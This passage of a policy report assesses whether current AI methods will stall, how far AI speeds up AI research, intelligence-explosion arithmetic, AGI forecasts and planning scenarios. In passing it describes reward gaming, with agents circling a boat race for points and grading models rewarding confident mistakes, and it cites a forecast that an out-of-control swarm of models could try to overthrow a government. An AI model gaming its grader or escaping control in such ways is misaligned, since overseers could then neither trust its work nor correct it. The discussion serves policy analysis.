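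Patel expects progress to continue. He gave even odds that AI could handle a small company's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role by 2032. His argument is therefore about whether the current paradigm is enough to reach AGI and how quickly AI will be put to practical use. A system that continually rewrote its own weights would fall outside the paradigm as defined here, so AGI built that way would not show that the paradigm is sufficient.

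An agency could test Sutton and Patel's argument about frozen weights by giving the same job to two AI agents and a newly hired person for three months. One agent would keep its notes throughout, while the other's would be wiped every week. If the agent that kept its notes improved as fast as the person, frozen weights would matter much less than Sutton and Patel think. If it did no better than the other agent, their argument would be right for that kind of job.

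### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalize far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a high score that took enormous practice is weak evidence of it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects neural networks to fail on problems outside their training data.

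These arguments share the reasoning that models need so many examples because they learn patterns close to those examples rather than the general rule. On this reasoning, models will fail on really new problems, and more examples will only change which problems are new to them.

Humans certainly learn from far less data than AI models do. A reporter for Transformer qualified for a driving test after 50 hours of supervised practice, whereas Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. Entrants in BabyLM, a research contest, can train their models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by age 13. Chinchilla's training run used about ten thousand times as much text.

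But these comparisons leave out evolution. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, suggested to Transformer that people may be better only at learning things relevant to the human world, because inherited biases help them. Inefficiency also matters less if a developer can train a model once and copy it millions of times, because it makes training more expensive but doesn't prevent it, provided that enough examples exist. Security work includes many fields with few examples, such as covert weapons programs, so the objection about inefficiency may apply there even if it fails in programming.

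### The experiments on brittle reasoning

People who argue that models match patterns without reasoning usually cite two studies from Apple. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren into templates and filled each one with 50 combinations of new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, although GPT-4o's score hardly changed.

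The researchers then added remarks that sounded relevant but didn't change the answer. In a problem about counting kiwis, for example, they mentioned that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, and some models subtracted five. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had the largest drop in accuracy, about 65 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 32 points and o1-preview's by 17.5.

Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2025 that many of the smaller drops were no larger than chance would produce on 100 questions. The new versions also tended to use larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder. Their reply weakens the finding about names and numbers, but not the one about irrelevant remarks.

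A 2025 study, *MATH-Perturb*, found that early reasoning models still had this weakness. It altered 279 competition problems so that the original solution method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 16 points lower and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 13 points lower, and some models applied the old method anyway. Part of the drop may be because the altered problems were harder. However, the gold-medal olympiad scores later that year are hard to explain as recall, because those problems were new.

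The other Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), used puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could raise without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The minimum number of moves for n disks is 2^n − 1, so it rises from 31 for five disks to 1,023 for ten. The researchers tested reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek and compared some of them with versions that did not reason at length.

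On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain puzzle size every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, though they had room to write more. Giving them the correct method made little difference.

The best-known rebuttal came within days from Alex Lawsen, who listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. He pointed out that a complete list of moves for a large tower would not fit within the models' output limit, and that some models had written that they were cutting the list short for that reason. When he asked for a program to print the moves, models solved a 15-disk tower. He also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the study had counted models as wrong for not solving them. Lawsen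 later said that he had written the paper partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but he was right about the impossible puzzles.

A Spanish team then repeated the experiments. When it removed the river-crossing puzzles that had no solution, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs of travelers. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, or 255 moves, even when the team let them work in stages. The output limit therefore explained only part of the collapse. The study is still evidence that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure step by step, even when they could write a program to do it. This is a real weakness, but much narrower than an inability to reason.

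The best evidence on brittleness would come from tracking, over several generations of models, the gap between scores on problems in a familiar form and scores on problems that need the same skill in an unfamiliar form. Testers would write the problems in pairs and measure how hard people find each one. If the models' gap shrank towards the human gap, that would count against Marcus's argument. If scores on the familiar problems rose while the gap stayed the same, continued progress would look much better on benchmarks than in an agency's own work.

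### Tasks without an answer key

Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, summed up a different worry in November 2025 when he wrote that earlier software automated what people could specify, while AI automates what they can verify. Transformer attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use to reinforcement learning on tasks with clear correct answers. Most staff work has no such answers, so if reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to score answers, its gains will stay in mathematics and code.

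Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning teaches models anything new even there. In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University let models attempt each problem many times. Models with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but after a hundred or more attempts the base models had solved more of the problems. The training seemed to make models better at finding answers they could already reach. But a month later, a team at Nvidia trained a model for longer on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts the base model had. So short training runs probably understate what the method can do.

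Developers can also replace the answer key with a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models using criteria that 262 doctors wrote for judging replies in 5,000 medical conversations. Another model checks each reply against the criteria. GPT-4o scored 32 percent and o3 60 percent. Other researchers have since used similar rubrics as rewards in training. Olympiad proofs are also a counterexample, because they run to several pages and human judges have to mark them.

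A model trained against a rubric can learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the job. OpenAI saw a simple form of this in its early days, when agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A grading model that gives confident prose higher scores could reward confident mistakes in an intelligence assessment.

This objection bears more directly on the continuation claim than the others do, because the claim requires success in two fields besides software. To settle it, experts should grade work in those fields every few months without knowing which system wrote each answer. If their grades rise along with the grading model's, developers have found a usable reward, but if only the grading model's scores rise, developers are training systems to get high scores from that model rather than to do better work.

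### Small errors over long tasks

LeCun also popularized the argument that errors compound. Suppose an agent has the same chance of success, p, at every step, and that one mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then p^n, which falls quickly as n grows:

| Success at each step | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
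| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The same arithmetic is also a reason for optimism, because each tenfold cut in the error rate lets the agent work for ten times as many steps. A gain that looks trivial on a short test can therefore greatly improve performance on a long task. The argument implies a ceiling only if the error rate cannot fall below some minimum, and nobody has shown that such a minimum exists. Bengio and colleagues report that coding agents could reliably complete some half-hour tasks by early 2026, up from less than ten minutes a year before. If errors simply compounded, the rate of mistakes that ruin a task would have fallen by about two-thirds.

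A mistake also causes a task to fail only if the agent doesn't repair it. An agent that succeeds at 99 percent of steps and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes has an effective success rate of 99.9 percent per step, which raises its chance of completing 100 steps from 37 to 90 percent. However, current systems are still weak at repairing their mistakes.

In September 2025, Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple operation to repeat, along with the plan and all the facts they needed. Models without extended reasoning made more mistakes once their earlier mistakes were in the record, and using larger models did not fix this. Reasoning models did not have this problem. GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in one go, while the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 432.

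Engineers can add the checking from outside the model. In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant, a technology company, solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They used a small, cheap OpenAI model, gave it one move at a time, and had several copies vote on each move. This method suits work that people can divide into tiny steps with a known procedure, so it would not help much with an investigation in which nobody knows the next step in advance.

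The assumption that every step carries the same risk also looks doubtful. If it were true, GPT-5 should have succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for nearly all of METR's roughly two-hour tasks, but on about two-thirds of them it either succeeded every time or failed every time. Many failures therefore seem to come from lacking a particular skill, which running the agent again won't fix.

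Testers could directly measure how well an agent corrects mistakes by planting one early in its work and recording how often it still finishes correctly. If that rate stayed flat over several generations of models while accuracy on single steps improved, compounding errors would become a serious argument that the approach will stall. For now, they are a better argument for having people check the agent's work during long tasks.

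### What AI researchers believe

The most quoted measure of expert doubt comes from AAAI (2025), the report of a 24-member panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. A survey of 475 people accompanied the panel's work. According to Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, 76 percent of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

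The phrase "current AI approaches" in the question covers more than language models, so the result is broader than the common summary that researchers doubt LLMs. "Scaling up" is narrower than the paradigm as defined here, because someone could doubt that scale alone is enough and still expect better training methods to make up the difference. The question was also only about whether scaling up would be enough to reach AGI, so a respondent who expected rapid progress for another decade, ending just short of AGI, would have been counted in the 76 percent.

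The sample has limits too. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67 percent of respondents worked in academia and 53 percent in North America. Respondents chose which parts of the survey to answer. Only 36 percent answered the questions for AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the report, so the AGI figure may also come from well under 475 people. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before most of the results described above.

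AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) gives a different figure, saying that 84 percent of AAAI members called neural-network architectures "insufficient to achieve AGI". An official who uses either number should quote the statement it belongs to. Both figures are good evidence that many academics in early 2025 doubted current approaches were enough to reach AGI, but they don't support a plan that assumes capability will level off.

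### The alternatives and their state today

RAND's *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) based its advice to government on such doubts. It argued against "hyperscaling", the strategy of reaching AGI through ever-larger language models. According to the summary in AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), RAND argued that the models are confident when wrong and falter when someone rephrases a simple problem. It also argued that high-quality text is finite and that the energy is becoming too expensive. RAND therefore recommended a portfolio of approaches for the competition with China, in which other technologies would supplement language models.

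The first two objections still have some force, as the experiments on brittle reasoning show. The supply objections now look weaker, because developers have kept paying for power and have found ways to train on model-generated data. But the case for a portfolio still holds as long as hyperscaling has a reasonable chance of failing and some alternatives might work.

RAND's alternatives include physics-informed neural networks and brain-inspired computing. Transformer reports that investors have put much more money into other approaches. The table covers both groups.

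| Approach | What it would change | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World models, including LeCun's design | The system learns how scenes change and what actions do | AMI Labs and World Labs have each raised about $1 billion; agents can use the worlds that Google's Genie 3 generates for only a few minutes |
| Reinforcement learning without human examples | The system learns everything by trial and error | Ineffable Intelligence raised more than $1 billion in April and has no product |
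| Neurosymbolic AI | Explicit rules or concepts supplement a neural network | Unreasonable Labs raised $13.5 million in March; the best results are in narrow fields |
| Physics-informed networks | Training penalizes answers that break known equations | Engineers use them in simulation; they are not general systems |
| Brain-inspired (neuromorphic) chips | Circuits exchange brief pulses, as neurons do, to save energy | Research machines, such as Intel's Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories |

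World models have the most momentum. A robot running V-JEPA 2, a version of LeCun's design, moved objects it had never seen. Even so, the chief executive of Odyssey, a company that builds world models, called today's general-purpose ones "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", which would put them at the level language models had reached in 2019. World models also need a great deal of video that is hard to collect, and startups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

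The case for learning without human examples rests on AlphaZero, which David Silver helped build at DeepMind. It learned chess by playing against itself and beat the leading chess program. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, but on tasks without them, Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, will face the same shortage of reliable rewards as everyone else.

Neurosymbolic AI has the longest history. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, presents it as a remedy for unreliability that would also allow smaller models and let systems reuse knowledge in symbolic form. GESDA's *Alternative AI* cites Google DeepMind's success in solving difficult geometry problems by combining a language model with a symbolic engine. DeepMind used specialized systems of this kind to reach the silver-medal standard at the 2024 mathematical olympiad. A year later it reached gold with a more general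 method, a version of Gemini that wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

The review *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) argues that engineers need to borrow more from the brain for machines to succeed in real-world environments. Brain-inspired chips might make such machines cheaper, but cheaper computation alone would not answer LeCun's or Sutton's arguments.

None of these approaches is close to replacing large language models for general work. GESDA notes that the success of deep learning draws resources away from its rivals, so their lag is weaker evidence against them than it seems. The frontier companies are also hedging. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new architectures. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas.

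A government that buys computing hardware for today's models might still be able to use it if the method changed. World models and reinforcement learning run on the same kinds of chips, and both need a lot of them. Neuromorphic computing is the only approach in the table that would require different hardware.

### Whether current systems could invent their successor

The strongest skeptics in the account by Sarma and colleagues think only people could make the creative leap to a new architecture. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who founded Unreasonable Labs, gives a reason for this view by comparing a language model to a very dense net. He argues that more data and parameters make the mesh finer but always leave some holes, and that the trained model can only recombine what it has already caught. His company's platform uses a network of concepts that can keep changing, which he thinks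 could lead to ideas outside the net.

It is hard to establish whether anything lies outside the net. The company says its platform proposed a material layered like a butterfly's wing when an engineer asked for a strong, flexible, light sheet. Transformer's reporter and editor gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got a similar proposal, though they admit they were not qualified to judge it. Scientists had been publishing on such structures for decades, so it is not clear that either system invented anything.

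Recombining known techniques may also be enough. Researchers had used attention in translation software since 2014, three years before the transformer. The transformer's inventors removed the recurrent network usually used with it and combined attention with other known techniques. If that counts as a creative leap, a system could in principle make it by proposing and testing many combinations. The tests would give the system information missing from its training data, and Cao's comparison leaves that information out. They would also be expensive, because a design that works in a small network often performs poorly in a large one.

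An AI system would provide clear evidence against the skeptics if it proposed, without a human outline, a previously unpublished architecture that still beat the transformer at equal cost after developers had scaled it up a thousandfold. Until then, the skeptics could be right about invention but still wrong about the pace of progress, because a system that produces no original ideas can still run experiments to test researchers' ideas.

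## Judging how far AI speeds up AI research

How much warning a government gets of a new model's abilities depends on how far AI speeds up AI research. Governments usually learn what a model can do when its developer releases it. By then the developer's staff may have been using it for months, partly to build the next one. If they use it for three months before release, governments are three months behind at today's pace of progress. If AI research went ten times faster, the same delay would leave governments behind by what now takes two and a half years.

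In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that the speedup could become extreme. They define an "intelligence explosion" as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The group of more than 20 researchers includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They focus on software because a developer can use a better model for research almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years.

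### From writing code to choosing the research

Coding was the first part of AI research that AI sped up. Anthropic says AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Faster coding lets researchers test more ideas, but people still have to run the tests and interpret the results.

Next, agents start to run the experiments. They launch a training run, monitor it, repair it when it crashes and analyze the results. Chan and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which an automated pipeline generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can be less strict than the main conference. At OpenAI, attendance has fallen at the sessions where specialists help researchers fix their experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

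The last step is to choose which questions to pursue. OpenAI says that people still set its priorities, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. Anthropic has tested a small part of this skill by finding moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showing Claude models only the work up to that point, and asking what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the person or the model had the better idea. The models sometimes did, but the test used only cases where the person had made a mistake, so it is weak evidence of who would choose better in ordinary research.

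If AI took over all of these steps, each model would do the work of building its successor. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Agents on one research benchmark used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so 10 trillion tokens would be enough for 20 million researcher-days each day. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way. They also assume that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's, and their calculation leaves none for customers.

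### The slowest step

A large workforce helps only with the work it can do. If AI does a share s of the work k times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole project speeds up by this factor:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose AI does 80 percent of the work ten times faster. A project that took 100 days now takes 20 days for the human part and 8 for the AI part, so the whole project goes about 3.6 times faster.

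| Share of work AI does | AI ten times faster | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.35 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, for example, human code review became the constraint as Claude produced more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

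The formula is too pessimistic if people freed from coding can help with the remaining work. For example, more reviewers can clear a backlog of code. But extra people can't speed up a training run, which may take three months or more. Developers might get around this delay by repeatedly improving the same model with post-training, though nobody knows how far this can go.

Some gains also have a low ceiling. If a program uses a chip at 50 percent of its possible efficiency, even the best AI engineer can only double its speed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of model training it is good at and progress is then held back by the other parts.

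### The return to research effort

Even if AI did all the research, progress might slow as the easy discoveries ran out. Economists describe this with the return to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Software efficiency here means how much AI work a developer gets from the same hardware.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling is harder and needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. Whether it comes sooner depends on which grows faster, the workforce or the difficulty. If the last doubling took 4.5 months, the next would take:

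| r | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | AI researchers available | Time to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 9 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 4.5 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 2 times | 3.2 months |

When r is above one, progress accelerates without any new chips. The acceleration cannot last forever, because physical limits must eventually push r below one.

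Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied the history of three areas of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent ranges for two of the three areas extend below one, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Using averages of the central estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before, and that progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

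Small changes in the assumptions shift that date considerably. The averages imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery, which is odd, since the authors warn that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. If twice as many researchers only doubled the rate, and r stayed the same, the 17 months would become 23. The calculation also starts from efficiency growth of about sixfold a year, and starting from threefold would turn the 17 months into 29.

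The estimates of r could be too high. They come from years when compute was growing quickly, and some software improvements, including the transformer, help most in large training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, the same ideas might have produced smaller gains. But most estimates leave out gains from post-training and better tools, which would raise r. Experiments could also become a bottleneck. The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and outsiders don't know whether they do.

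### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks the share of the company's AI research that AI does with only high-level human supervision. According to Anthropic, as cited by Chan and colleagues, that share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The rise is very fast, but it may speed up research only modestly. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

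The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with much of the other 74 percent. It could be smaller if agents do a lot of extra work that nobody would have given to a person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet" about AI that designs its own successor without people.

OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not specify a success rate. During the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. The latest success rate for tasks of that length is 35 percent, so if people still intervene as often, fewer than one in five attempts succeeds without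 help.

OpenAI also reports that its research organization uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs all night and fails still adds to the total. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its usage figures.

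Cunningham, who works at METR, and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They estimate that progress would keep accelerating this way if each additional ECI point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain has been about 9 percent per point.

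The gap between 9 and 15 percent is wider than it looks, because the gains compound. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a gain of 9 percent per point would make research a little over three times as productive in a year, while 15 percent would make it seven times as productive. Below the threshold, AI can still speed up research, but the speedup depends on companies adding chips and people.

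The paper calls this a rough calculation and says the figure has probably been rising. But the calculation relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and those reports may be badly wrong. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The real feedback could therefore be weaker than 9 percent.

### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

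Chan and colleagues accept that AI has not reached this threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close. They cite tentative extrapolations that AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. They want governments to prepare now, because an explosion would leave too little time for ordinary policymaking.

Pachocki and Clark have a financial interest in the question, since investors may pay more for a company that seems close to automating research. But that interest doesn't easily explain a request for regulation. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules on the same weekend that OpenAI published its progress. Hinton and Bengio, who do not work for a frontier company, signed the same argument.

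The best evidence against them is the public record, in which the highest ECI score has climbed steadily since September 2024, with no obvious jump as AI took over the coding. Ramez Naam also gives low estimates of how reliably agents do real research. Todd concludes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Marcus objects in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that AI is good at optimizing code, whereas AGI needs new ideas.

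AI could be speeding up research even if the public trend is steady. If discoveries are getting harder, AI may be keeping progress from slowing. Public scores also leave out unreleased models. METR found a faster rise inside Anthropic, though its finding doesn't separate AI's help from the effect of more chips. Overall, the evidence supports a useful speedup today but not a self-sustaining one.

Marcus's objection matters less for security planning than for forecasting AGI. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms but not much better at most other work. They think this acceleration could plausibly extend to other tasks that are easy to verify, such as mathematics and coding. A government could then face a sudden jump in cyberattack capability while its analysts saw little change in their own tools.

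People also use "intelligence explosion" for very different outcomes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) includes cases in which AI only multiplies the speed of progress or the gains quickly fizzle out. Planners who hear a forecast of an intelligence explosion should ask how much faster progress would become, and for how long.

### Figures to obtain from the laboratories

Sarma and colleagues consider the acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains, but outsiders can't measure it well. To estimate r, analysts divide the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort, counting both in doublings. Published estimates of efficiency growth include 2.5-fold, threefold and tenfold a year. If research effort tripled each year, those figures would give an r of 0.8, 1 and 2.1. Analysts therefore cannot tell from public data whether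 the feedback would fade or accelerate.

A government would need at least these figures from each leading company:

| Figure | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, each quarter | Growth in software efficiency | A test on small models may miss gains that appear only at large scale |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers | Growth in research effort | Headcounts may include people who do no research |
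| Share of adopted research improvements that came from AI | How far automation has gone | Counting lines of code rewards volume |
| Success and intervention rates on real research tasks | How much AI can do alone | Companies may leave out cases that are hard to judge |
| Scores of the best internal model, with the date staff first used it | How far outsiders are behind | The tests may be too easy |
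| Compute used by each class of model | Where research effort is moving | Totals can hide a shift |

The last row has a recent example. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model. Within a week, the compute for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell 59 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed compute. An inspector who saw only the total would have seen little change.

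Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded, and left out the uncertain cases. It also counted managers and people who build infrastructure as "researchers". OpenAI disclosed these choices, but if another company made different ones, their figures would not be comparable. If a high figure triggered new restrictions, a company would have a reason to report a low one. Independent auditors inside the company could reduce these problems by choosing the tasks and repeating some of the measurements.

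Experts disagree about whether disclosure should be compulsory. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports to officials and outside auditors. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would have companies publish most of the data on automation voluntarily and would limit legal requirements to matters such as risk management and incidents. But if disclosure is voluntary, a company can stop publishing when the figures become awkward. Sarma and colleagues also expect competitive pressure to make companies reluctant to share the figures. Confidential reports to the government would expose fewer trade secrets than publication.

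Bills before Congress would cover part of this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These disclosures would help officials respond to a dangerous internal model, but they would not include the spending and efficiency figures needed to calculate r.

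## Turning uncertain forecasts into a plan

Published forecasts of AGI range from 2028 to 2116, and officials are most likely to hear the ones from four groups. Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines its users' predictions. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, models how AI could speed up its own development. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) questions a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-range questions. AI Impacts, another research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2023. Each group asks about a different event:

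| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a fixed list of tests | August 2028 |
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | AI matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | About 2030 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder list, including robotics | October 2032 |
| FRI superforecasters | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
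| FRI experts | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | Full automation of labor | 2116 |

The Metaculus dates come from its July 2026 question list, and the FRI dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. The others come from Sarma and colleagues, who recorded Kokotajlo's estimate early that year, after he had pushed it back from about 2027.

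The 69-year gap between the two AI Impacts dates is odd, because machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job. Even when the definition stays the same, rewording the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

But definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project and FRI both set the bar near the top of the human range, yet their dates are about 20 years apart because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. FRI's dates also assume that most of its panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100. The panel gave that an 80 percent chance, so a median of 2050 implies only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by then.

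None of these forecasters has a track record on AGI, because it has not happened. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions in which experts did no better than amateurs, and forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they made the prediction. The FRI dates, 21 and 24 years ahead, fall within that range. FRI says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Metaculus dates are probably too early, because its questions need verifiable events, which tend to be easier to achieve than AGI itself.

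The direction of change in forecasts is more informative than any one date. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues rate that shift, along with trends in compute and investment, as a robust signal, and give specific dates their lowest rating.

### Scenarios instead of a date

Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues think planners should treat AGI the same way. An official can learn very little from a 20 percent forecast about whether a particular action would change the odds. With a scenario, the official can work out what the agency would need and how long it would take to get it. Planners should choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding.

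Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically. Separating a slowdown from a plateau gives four scenarios. The table illustrates them, starting from METR's 12-hour software horizon of February 2026, under the assumption that horizons double every four months until the end of the year.

| Scenario | From January 2027 | Software horizon at the end of 2028 | Main problem for the planner |
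|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | Horizons stop growing | 70 hours | Rivals catch up, and the advantage goes to whoever uses the models best |
| Slower | Compute budgets stop growing, and horizons double every 16 months | 200 hours | Long contracts assume faster progress |
| Continued | Horizons double every four months | 4,500 hours | Models go out of date before agencies can approve them |
| Accelerating | Each doubling takes less time than the last | No useful estimate | Capabilities arrive before officials know about them |

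These figures are illustrative and very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for the 12-hour starting point alone means that the 200 hours in the slower scenario could be anywhere from about 90 to 1,100. Still, the scenarios lead to different results for the continuation claim, which requires 160 hours by the end of 2028. The claim fails if progress stalls. In the slower scenario, it narrowly passes in software and could easily fail in the other two fields.

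Most of the critics discussed in "Testing the arguments that the approach will stall" doubt that the current approach will reach AGI, but not that it will keep improving. If progress stalls by 2027, the cause is therefore more likely to be a collapse in spending than a failure of the method.

Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, is at the other extreme. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026), he expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research. He sees a risk that an out-of-control swarm of models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. The evidence in "Judging how far AI speeds up AI research" supports a useful speedup so far, not a runaway one. But even a planner who disagrees with Christiano has enough reason to include his scenario, because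 Christiano is well informed and few existing plans would cope if he were right.

### How quickly rivals catch up

Each scenario also needs an assumption about who else has the technology. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. A few months earlier, it had estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models overall. The open-weight figure is smaller partly because it includes American models, such as Meta's, which were among the leaders for much of that period.

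Z.ai's founder more recently predicted that China would match Fable, released in June 2026, before the first quarter of 2027. That implies a lag of less than seven months. He has an interest in sounding confident, but his figure is in line with the measured average.

If time horizons double every four months, a rival seven months behind has a horizon about 30 percent as long as the leader's. That gap is large, but it doesn't protect anyone for long. If the best American model can do something at the start of a two-year budget, a Chinese model will probably be able to do it with 17 months of the budget left. No government can recall a capable open-weight model once it has been released.

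These averages come from general benchmarks, so the lag in a particular skill, such as finding software flaws, could be much shorter or longer. A spy who stole a model's weights would eliminate the lag. How much a lag matters also depends on the pace of progress. If progress stalls, rivals catch up within a year and the leader gains nothing from having been first. If progress accelerates, a seven-month lag could represent as much progress as now takes several years.

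### Testing the scenarios against five security problems

A set of scenarios is useful only if it exercises the problems an agency might actually face. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave a Senate subcommittee a list to check against. Mitre, a vice president at RAND, asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He then described five ways in which AGI could threaten security:

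- a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that it disarms an enemy at a stroke
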